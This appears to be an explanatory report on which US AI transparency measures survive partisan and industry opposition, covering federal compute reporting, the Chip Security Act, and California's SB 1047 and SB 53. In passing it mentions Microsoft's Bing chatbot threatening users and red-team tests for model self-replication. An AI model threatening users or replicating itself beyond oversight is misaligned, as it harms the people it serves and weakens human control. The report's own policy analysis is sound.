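# Which AI transparency laws survive partisan and industry opposition in the United States

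## What AI transparency laws collect and how they survive

AI transparency laws require companies that build or use artificial intelligence to disclose information about it to the public or to a government office. In the United States, most of the activity is in the states. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in the 2026 session, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. California, New York and Illinois now each have a law about the most powerful models. Presidents and federal agencies have tried to collect similar information.

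AI transparency laws belong to a wider category called information-gathering policy, which covers rules whose main effect is to make someone disclose, report, record or allow inspection, without banning a product or requiring a license for it. For example, the category includes a law that makes landlords tell tenants they are screened with AI, but not a law that forbids the screening.

AI transparency rules differ in who can read what companies disclose. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes rules that require companies to publish information from rules that require them to report it privately to an agency. Publication lets academics, civil society groups and independent researchers help check the information. Private reports can include trade secrets and security details that companies could not safely publish.

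### The five instruments

Reporting requirements are the most familiar instrument. They make a developer write a document and post it, send it to an agency, or both. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has examples of each. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report on its uses, its restrictions and the results of their risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade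 secrets or security. They must also send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the risks from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months, which is not made public.

Incident databases collect reports of things that went wrong. A California developer has 15 days to tell Cal OES about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can file reports too. Developers submit theirs in confidence through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES. CalMatters (2025) reported that the contents of developers' reports are closed to public records requests, so journalists cannot obtain them, and that legislators and the governor may receive them with trade secrets blacked out. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature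 and the governor a yearly summary without company names.

Whistleblower provisions stop employers from punishing or silencing employees who report concerns, but they don't require anyone to report. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a concern about catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Their reports are exempt from public records requests. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law, so it may not cover concerns about a model that is dangerous but legal.

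Compute disclosures let a government learn who is training very large models, where, and with how many chips. The main American attempt to require them was a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 on President Biden's instruction. Companies building the most advanced systems would have reported regularly to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, including on their safety tests and on how they protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Only the government would have read the reports. Winter and Bullock estimated that the whole burden would amount to about five companies each sending an email every few months.

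An evaluation mandate requires a developer to let an outsider examine its model or its safety practices. The examiner may be a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, or a private auditor, as Illinois will require from 2028. An auditor can judge whether a company's safety plan is good enough or only check whether the company follows it, which is much easier. How much the public learns depends on the statute. California has no audit mandate, but it requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments.

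This last instrument is the closest to licensing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release. The test would fall short of a license because CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

### How officials make and unmake these rules

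A president can issue an executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies, without asking Congress, and the next president can revoke it just as easily. A statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress, or of a state legislature, and normally the signature of the president or governor. Repealing it takes another statute. An agency rule falls between the two. An agency drafts it under powers that an existing statute grants, publishes the draft, takes comments and then issues a final version. The Commerce Department never finalized its proposed AI rule, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about industry and national defense. Some conservatives objected to that legal basis, but Winter and Bullock note that the AI companies did not object to the basic idea in their comments. President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, and officials then abandoned the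 rule.

A bill in Congress goes first to a committee. At a session called a markup, committee members propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber for a floor vote. Few bills get that far, and Congress enacted only 27 in 2023. Sponsors therefore like to attach their text to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense bill, which Congress cannot easily let fail. Opponents of state AI laws tried this too in 2025, when they put a moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

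Governors can veto a bill, as Gavin Newsom did in 2024 with SB 1047, a California safety bill that preceded SB 53. They can also use the threat of a veto to bargain. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier-model law, on condition that lawmakers would amend it to match California's law almost exactly (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*).

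Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law, and so can an agency acting within powers that Congress gave it, but a president cannot do it by order alone. Trump's December 2025 order instead directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and pressed agencies to withhold some broadband money from states with laws that the administration considers onerous.

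### Four tests of survival

"Survival" can mean several things, and a measure may manage one and miss another. Four tests separate them:

1. Lawmakers enacted the measure, or officials issued it in final form.
2. It outlasted a change of party in power.
3. It withstood preemption and lawsuits.
4. It has produced information.

A law cannot be counted as passing a test it has not faced. Democrats have governed California continuously since Newsom signed SB 53, so nobody knows how the law would fare under Republicans. Results on the third test can also be provisional. In an early challenge to California's AB 2013, a 2024 law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, a federal court declined to block the law, but it was ruling only on whether to suspend the law while the case continued.

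The fourth test is the easiest to overlook. In a hypothetical case, a state legislature passes an AI Incident Act by 110 votes to 2. The act requires developers to report any "serious malfunction" to the state's consumer office within 30 days, but it doesn't define the term or give the office money for staff. Three years later, the office has received three complaints about rude chatbots and one test entry. The act passes the first test because it won a near-unanimous vote and has not been repealed, but it fails the fourth because it has collected no reports of serious malfunctions.

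*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades these stages separately, with criteria for whether an official reporting channel exists, whether anyone is legally required to use it, and whether officials have published records of particular incidents they received or handled. Something like the invented case may already have happened in Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository, possibly because the scope of the duty is unclear.

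California's definition of a critical safety incident is clearer but narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If the first yearly summary from Cal OES is nearly empty, readers will have trouble telling whether few incidents occurred or few met the definition.

Large developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before any state required it, as California legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53. A published framework is therefore weak evidence that a law has produced new information. Better evidence would be a document from a company that had not published one before, or a detail that companies used to leave out.

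### The case for gathering information first

Information-gathering policy appeals partly because people can support it without settling experts' disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The best-known example is *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for TIME weeks after Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, had disagreed about the bill and still did.

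Ball and Kokotajlo began with the uncertainty in forecasts for the coming decade, which ranged from a change like the arrival of word processing to machines more capable than people. The people best placed to narrow that range worked at a handful of companies that now rarely published their research. Yet these companies also said that AI policy should come from democratic deliberation. Ball and Kokotajlo answered that the public cannot deliberate about systems it knows nothing about, and that this ignorance can lead to a clumsy law that does harm or to no law when one is needed.

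They proposed four measures. A developer would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, perhaps anonymously through a federal institute. It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow. It would also publish, with redactions, its "safety case", which is its reasoning for concluding that a model will not cause a catastrophe, but no regulator would have to approve it. Employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection, and they suggested the final text of SB 1047 as a starting point. A year later, SB 53 covered part of this. It protects whistleblowers and requires summaries of risk assessments, but a developer need not publish the goals it trains for, and information about models still in internal use goes to Cal OES in confidence.

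*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a lack of evidence about AI's harms is itself a reason to legislate. The paper responds to politicians and investors who wanted to delay regulation until there was better evidence of harm. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone the ban but not the label, because labeling is one way to produce evidence.

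They also argue that the evidence won't emerge on its own, since companies hold much of it and have reasons to withhold it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers routinely advise firms against putting known dangers in writing because a plaintiff may later find the document, so a careful company may decide not to record them unless the law requires it.

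Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, incident reports, compute records and whistleblower protection. By their count, as of February 2025 the United States had one in full, a government AI institute, and partial proposals for two more.

The strength of the argument depends on what compliance costs. Winter and Bullock call the burden negligible, which is plausible for a quarterly email but less so for a yearly audit, as they partly concede. They also assume that the government can understand the information it receives. Agencies struggle to hire staff who can do this, which is one reason Winter and Bullock want collection to start early, while mistakes still do little harm.

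### The objection: disclosure in place of protection

Critics who want stronger rules worry that legislators will pass a disclosure law and consider the job done, and Colorado's experience gives them some support. The state's 2024 AI Act imposed a duty of care on companies whose systems make important decisions about people, and required risk management programs and impact assessments. The Justice Department joined a federal lawsuit against the act, and a court paused enforcement before the act took effect. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement centered on notice and disclosure, as Engine recounts. Consumers lost the duty of care, but it had never protected anyone, and by then the only alternative to a disclosure law may have been no law.

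The disclosures can also be poor. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines AB 2013, which requires developers to say whether their training data include copyrighted works. That does not tell a novelist whether her novel was among them. The legislature named no agency to enforce the law and set no standard format, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A frank answer could expose a developer to a copyright suit, so saying little may cost it less. The paper compares this with American food labels, the usual model for AI disclosure. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal regulators later stopped random sampling.

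SB 53 is stronger on this point. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a large developer that breaks its own published framework is liable even if it disclosed everything. But the developer writes the framework and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

A disclosure law can also delay further regulation. Casper and colleagues note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to put off regulation, and a legislature that is still collecting reports can tell anyone who asks for stricter rules that it is waiting for evidence. Anthropic, a leading developer, argued in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that transparency requirements could help give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted. Ball and Kokotajlo made the same argument, but a company has an interest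 in how long that decision takes. SB 53 provides for yearly reports to the legislature but sets no date by which legislators must act on them.

Some critics of regulation fear the opposite, that the reports will lead straight to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but only if the information persuaded lawmakers. Bullock (2026), writing separately about the same essay, concedes that gathering information first does not go far enough for someone already confident that strict rules are worth the lost innovation, though it would still be better than the status quo.

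## Compute reporting and chip tracking

The federal government began with a reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but one section affected private companies by giving the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from anyone training the largest models or running the largest computing clusters.

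### What the order required

A president needs a statute to command a private company, and Biden used the Defense Production Act, which is best known for letting the government give military orders priority over other orders. Section 705 of the act also lets the government demand information from businesses, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long used it to survey defense suppliers. A company that willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, and a responsible individual risks up to a year in prison. The statute also restricts publishing confidential answers.

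The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Companies could dispute whether a model fit that description, so the order added numerical thresholds that would apply until Commerce wrote its own. A model met the threshold if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A computing cluster met the threshold if its machines were in one data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

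A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations at its theoretical top speed. Real training runs use only part of that speed, so a month is more realistic. The cluster would hold between 50,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and few companies owned close to that many in 2023.

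Developers above the threshold had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, how they protected it from intruders, who held the model's weights, and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies were to send whatever they had found on help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of large clusters had to report where they were and how much computing power each one had.

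Because the reporting duty covered planned training, the government could in principle learn about a model months before it existed, whereas California's law ties its transparency report to a model's release.

### The proposed rule and the repeal

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, especially on safety tests. BIS also ran a pilot survey that year. The government did not publish the answers, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were useful. The answers may have described plans more than finished models, since Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was by public estimates one of the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

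In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent version. A company would notify the bureau every quarter if it had done, or expected to do within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations, or if it had acquired a cluster above the threshold. BIS kept the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second but raised its networking speed requirement to 300 gigabits per second. After a notification, the bureau would send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. In each of the next seven quarters, the company would have to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

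BIS expected at most 15 companies to qualify and estimated the total burden at about 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. This is much more than the occasional email Winter and Bullock had in mind, but still trivial for a company that can afford the chips.

The most serious objection was legal. Conservative critics argued that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure weapons and supplies, and that permanent monitoring of a civilian industry went beyond that purpose. Defenders could answer that section 705 expressly covers industry studies and that the military was already a customer for AI. Their case is stronger for quarterly reports on chip clusters, which look much like ordinary industrial surveys, than for mandatory disclosure of a chatbot's safety test results. No court ever decided the question.

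BIS would also have held details of every leading AI company's security arrangements and test results in one place, which would have been a valuable target for foreign spies. It asked for comments on how to protect this information.

Opposition to the order as a whole ended the reporting requirement. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered officials to review everything that agencies had done under it. BIS had not finished its rule, so the reporting requirement had no other legal basis, and AI companies had little reason to fight for it.

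Section 705 is still law, and another president could try to use it in the same way. The AI Safety Institute, set up after the order, continued under a new name. The figure of 10^26 operations also survived in state law.

### Compute as a report and compute as a threshold

A rule can require companies to disclose how much compute they have, or it can use a compute threshold to decide which companies must meet other requirements. Biden's order did both. California, New York and Illinois adopted only the threshold.

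Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another uses 2 × 10^26. California's SB 53 requires the second company to publish a transparency report about its model, but the company doesn't have to include how much compute it used. The first company has no duties under the law, not even to show the state that it stayed below the threshold. An official who suspected otherwise would have to start with an investigation, an insider's tip or an outside estimate. Under the proposed federal rule, the government would have known about the first company's cluster, if it was large enough, and could have asked the company questions.

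Legislators still have good reasons to like the compute threshold. It limits a law to a few rich companies, which addresses the complaint that regulation will crush startups. Legislators can use it without creating an office to receive and guard secret reports. Once a legislature has written the number into a statute, a president cannot remove it by revoking an executive order.

The threshold can become outdated because developers learn to get better results from the same amount of compute. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations today may be more capable than one trained with more than that two years ago. The European Union uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. A government that collects compute figures can use them to see when its threshold no longer catches the right models, but a state that uses compute only as a threshold needs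 another way to find out.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

A foreign company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them over the internet. Rules requiring American cloud providers to identify their customers address this problem. Trump first ordered such rules on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, when he directed the Commerce Department to write regulations making providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was meant to help trace hackers who rent American servers.

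Biden's order added AI to the plan. In January 2024 Commerce proposed requiring cloud providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to certify every year that they had a system for doing so. Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer paid to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers, which are separate from the Defense Production Act. Cloud trade groups objected to the cost and warned that customers would move to foreign competitors.

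Commerce had not finalized the rule when Biden left office, and it does not appear to have done so since. Trump's revocation removed the instruction about AI training but left his own 2021 order in place, so the authority for basic identity checks remained while the authority for the AI reports ended. Biden's last chip rule, issued in January 2025, divided the world into tiers for chip exports and put conditions on data centers abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use through the cloud. The bill would let Commerce restrict access, and any identity checks would depend on how the department used that power.

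### The Chip Security Act

The most successful proposal to collect information about compute concerns chips that have left the country. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address reports that smugglers were getting restricted AI chips into China (Nellis, Reuters). A report by the House select committee on China had already found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used advanced Nvidia chips, and Asianet Newsable says this finding prompted the bill.

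The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware, something physical, or periodic audits of the buyer's site. Exporters would have to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of a forbidden destination, or when there was evidence of tampering. Commerce could also record the location and user of every exported chip, but the act wouldn't require it to.

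The best-known technical option is a location check based on delay. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing needs at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A chip that answers in 5 milliseconds cannot be in Beijing. A smuggler could delay the answer, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. The check depends on the key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

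The committee approved the bill 42–0. Legis1, a legislative news site, counted 30 backers, 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats. Outside Congress, the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, and the conservative Heritage Foundation supported it. In Heritage's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) called the bill a practical way to learn where American chips go.

The version that won unanimous support was weaker than the original. The committee's version gives Commerce a year, rather than 180 days, to impose the basic requirement. A study of stronger mechanisms is now due after two years instead of one, and Commerce "may" rather than "shall" require them afterward. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, calculates that improved mechanisms might not arrive until four years after enactment, and assumes that pressure from the chip industry explains the changes. Rehman also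 points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, which gives a dishonest buyer time to move things around.

Nvidia makes most of the chips in question, and its position has been unclear. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. The company later said, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill's text rules out interpreting it to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip working outside a set area. That addresses the fear that Washington could turn off a customer's chips but doesn't fully address the security concern, since any function that responds to outside signals gives attackers another possible target. Commerce could avoid this problem by choosing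 inspections.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could meet the requirements, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Newsroom America's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so the claim rests on Foster's word. It is more plausible because Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in.

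Nvidia then took partial steps on its own. On November 30, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported new measures, days before Huang was due to testify in Congress. The measures include requiring certain overseas cloud providers to verify where their Nvidia chips are, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026). This may catch some smuggling sooner than a statute with a one-year deadline. But Nvidia can change its own policy, and a company policy by itself gives BIS no right to see the results. It also lets the industry argue that the law is unnecessary.

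### The defense bills

The Chip Security Act's best chance of enactment is the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders offer together, would include the act and two other proposals. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of AI chips to China, and the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. Both are mainly export controls, so the Chip Security Act is the only one of the three whose main purpose is to gather information. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three.

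By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, H.R. 8800, while the Senate's text was still its Armed Services Committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November, the three chip proposals were still only under consideration for the Senate bill. Rehman wrote on November 18 that negotiators were expected to release the final text in December. At the start of December 2026, the location checks had broad support in both parties but were not law.

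The previous year's defense bill shows why the outcome is uncertain. In October 2025 the Senate easily passed a version that would have made Nvidia and its rival AMD offer chips to American buyers before Chinese ones. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called the vote a setback for the industry's efforts to block the measure, but the final act left it out. However, that measure would have directly reduced Nvidia's sales, while location checks cost the company much less.

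### Data centers' electricity and water

Under Biden's order, the government would have learned where the largest computing clusters were. Electricity records could now show some of those locations, because large data centers use so much power. The Energy Department estimated that data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028.

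An earlier federal attempt to collect such figures failed within weeks. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics office, ordered cryptocurrency miners, whose buildings are much like data centers, to report their electricity use. The agency used an emergency procedure to skip the usual comment period. A mining company and a Texas trade group sued, a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the agency agreed to drop it and destroy the answers it had received.

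Congress has now created a narrower reporting duty. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (Public Law 119-155), which Trump signed on December 3, 2026, mainly speeds up permits for energy and other infrastructure. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) describes a provision that makes utilities separately report the electricity they sell to data centers. Its source is a fact sheet by Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, about the bill as it stood before the Senate passed it on November 19. The provision almost certainly reached the final law. The Senate did not vote again between the House's approval on December 1 and Trump's signature, so the House must have accepted the Senate's text.

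The utility must do the reporting, not the data center's operator. The figures will show how much electricity data centers buy, but not which chips they run or whether anyone is training a model there.

The bill passed the Senate 62–33, with 15 Democrats in favor and two Republicans against. In the House, far more Democrats opposed it than supported it (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). The fight was over environmental reviews, limits on lawsuits and the rights of Native American tribes. The reporting clause was a small part of the nearly 500-page bill, attached to provisions meant to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Business groups wanted the bill as a whole.

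Published accounts of the act mention no duty to report water use, though other proposals would have required it. In January 2026, House Democrats Rob Menendez and Greg Casar introduced the Data Center Transparency Act as one of a pair of bills on data centers (Portuondo 2026, *Democrats target data centers’ energy, water use*). Together, the bills would have set renewable-energy targets and required water reporting. Another proposal, which GovInfo reproduces from the Congressional Record, would have had the government publish yearly totals of data centers' energy and water use by region, based on anonymized reports. There is no sign that Congress enacted any of these proposals.

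## California: SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2025, on its second attempt, California wrote into statute the threshold of 10^26 operations, which had lasted less than fifteen months as federal policy. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047 (2024), which would have made developers liable in court for careless handling of dangerous models. He signed SB 53 (2025), which mainly requires developers to publish how they handle the dangers.

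### What SB 1047 would have required

The entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, reproduces the bill. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the extra training was large enough and cost more than $10 million.

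Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a full shutdown quickly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded. That exception was a concession to companies that release their models' weights.

Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage. It would also have had to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not have released the model. The developer would have judged the risk itself and would not have needed an official's approval, so this was not a license.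 The attorney general could have challenged the developer's judgment in court.

Under SB 1047, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026. The developer would have published a redacted audit report and given the attorney general the full one on request. A senior executive would have signed a yearly statement of compliance. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's audit rules and safety guidance. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, similar to a requirement for foreign customers in unfinished federal rules.

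If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model with $200 million in training compute, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders.

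Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about its duty of "reasonable care". Opponents said that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for such a new technology, and that developers who release their model weights would be blamed for what other people did with them. Supporters answered that negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly spelled out in advance what a court would consider.

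### The veto

*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes OpenAI as one of SB 1047's Silicon Valley opponents. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill.

Democrats were also divided over SB 1047. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress intervened against it, which Pho (2026) calls an unusual move in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which were among the groups behind the bill, jointly expressed their disappointment at its veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB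 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by a vote of 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to the website California Compute. In August, after months of lobbying, the final version passed each chamber by roughly three to one.

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He said the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people use a model and would apply strict standards to a large model even for basic tasks. Finally, he said its rules did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

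Newsom's first reason is hard to reconcile with the industry's complaints. The size threshold kept small companies out of the bill, so meeting his objection by covering small, specialized models would have worried startups more. Newsom remained open to state regulation, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that safety protocols had to be adopted.

### The expert working group

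When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts would advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then headed the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17.

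The report took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check those disclosures, that employees who raise concerns be protected, and that government collect incident reports. It drew on older industries, including tobacco, where companies had known about dangers long before the public did. The group found that computing power was the most practical measure of a model's training cost for setting thresholds, but that it worked best combined with other measures.

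*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, traces the logic of SB 53 to this work. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they know the most about their systems. It requires them to disclose the evidence, and government then checks what they say.

The timing supports a connection between the report and SB 53. The bill began in early 2025 as a measure to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added the transparency requirements in July, three weeks after the report came out. The legislature praised the group's principles in the statute's opening findings, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. Newsom had asked for an evidence-based approach and would have found it hard to reject a bill based on his own experts'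 advice. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.

### What SB 53 kept, dropped and added

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (in force, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Over 10^26 operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
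| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop all its copies | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | Developer discloses how far outside evaluators took part |
| Executives | Yearly signed statement of compliance | No statement, but a ban on misleading ones about catastrophic risk |
| Cloud companies | Identify large customers | No requirement |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
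| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days |
| Employees | Protection for all staff, including contractors | Special protection for staff who handle critical risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for later violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also added two provisions that companies that feared a patchwork of laws had reason to like. Cal OES may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, and cities and counties may not make their own new rules on catastrophic risk.

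Some of the cuts to SB 53 came late. In September, legislators removed independent audits, which were in a summer version of the bill and were to begin in 2030. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law.

### Votes and signature

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, the Assembly passed it by 59–7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The unanimous vote came before Wiener added the transparency requirements, so senators were voting on whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster.

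LegiScan does not break the votes down by party, but part of the split can be worked out. Democrats held 30 of the 40 Senate seats, so at least seven Republicans voted for the May version. The eight senators who voted no in September were probably Republicans. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the 59 Assembly members who voted in favor, of whom 55 were Democrats and four were Republicans (Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez). The other 16 Assembly Republicans either voted no or did not vote. Both of SB 53's legislative sponsors were Democrats.

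This is weaker bipartisan support than the 42–0 committee vote for the Chip Security Act. Democrats in Sacramento could pass bills without Republican votes, but they needed the support of their own governor, who listened to the AI companies.

AI companies opposed SB 53 less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. OpenAI did not, and had urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European arrangements. After he signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta welcomed parts of it. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations still objected, arguing mainly that Congress should set one national rule. The California Legislature's floor analysis lists Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors, so the advocates were largely the same people as in 2024.

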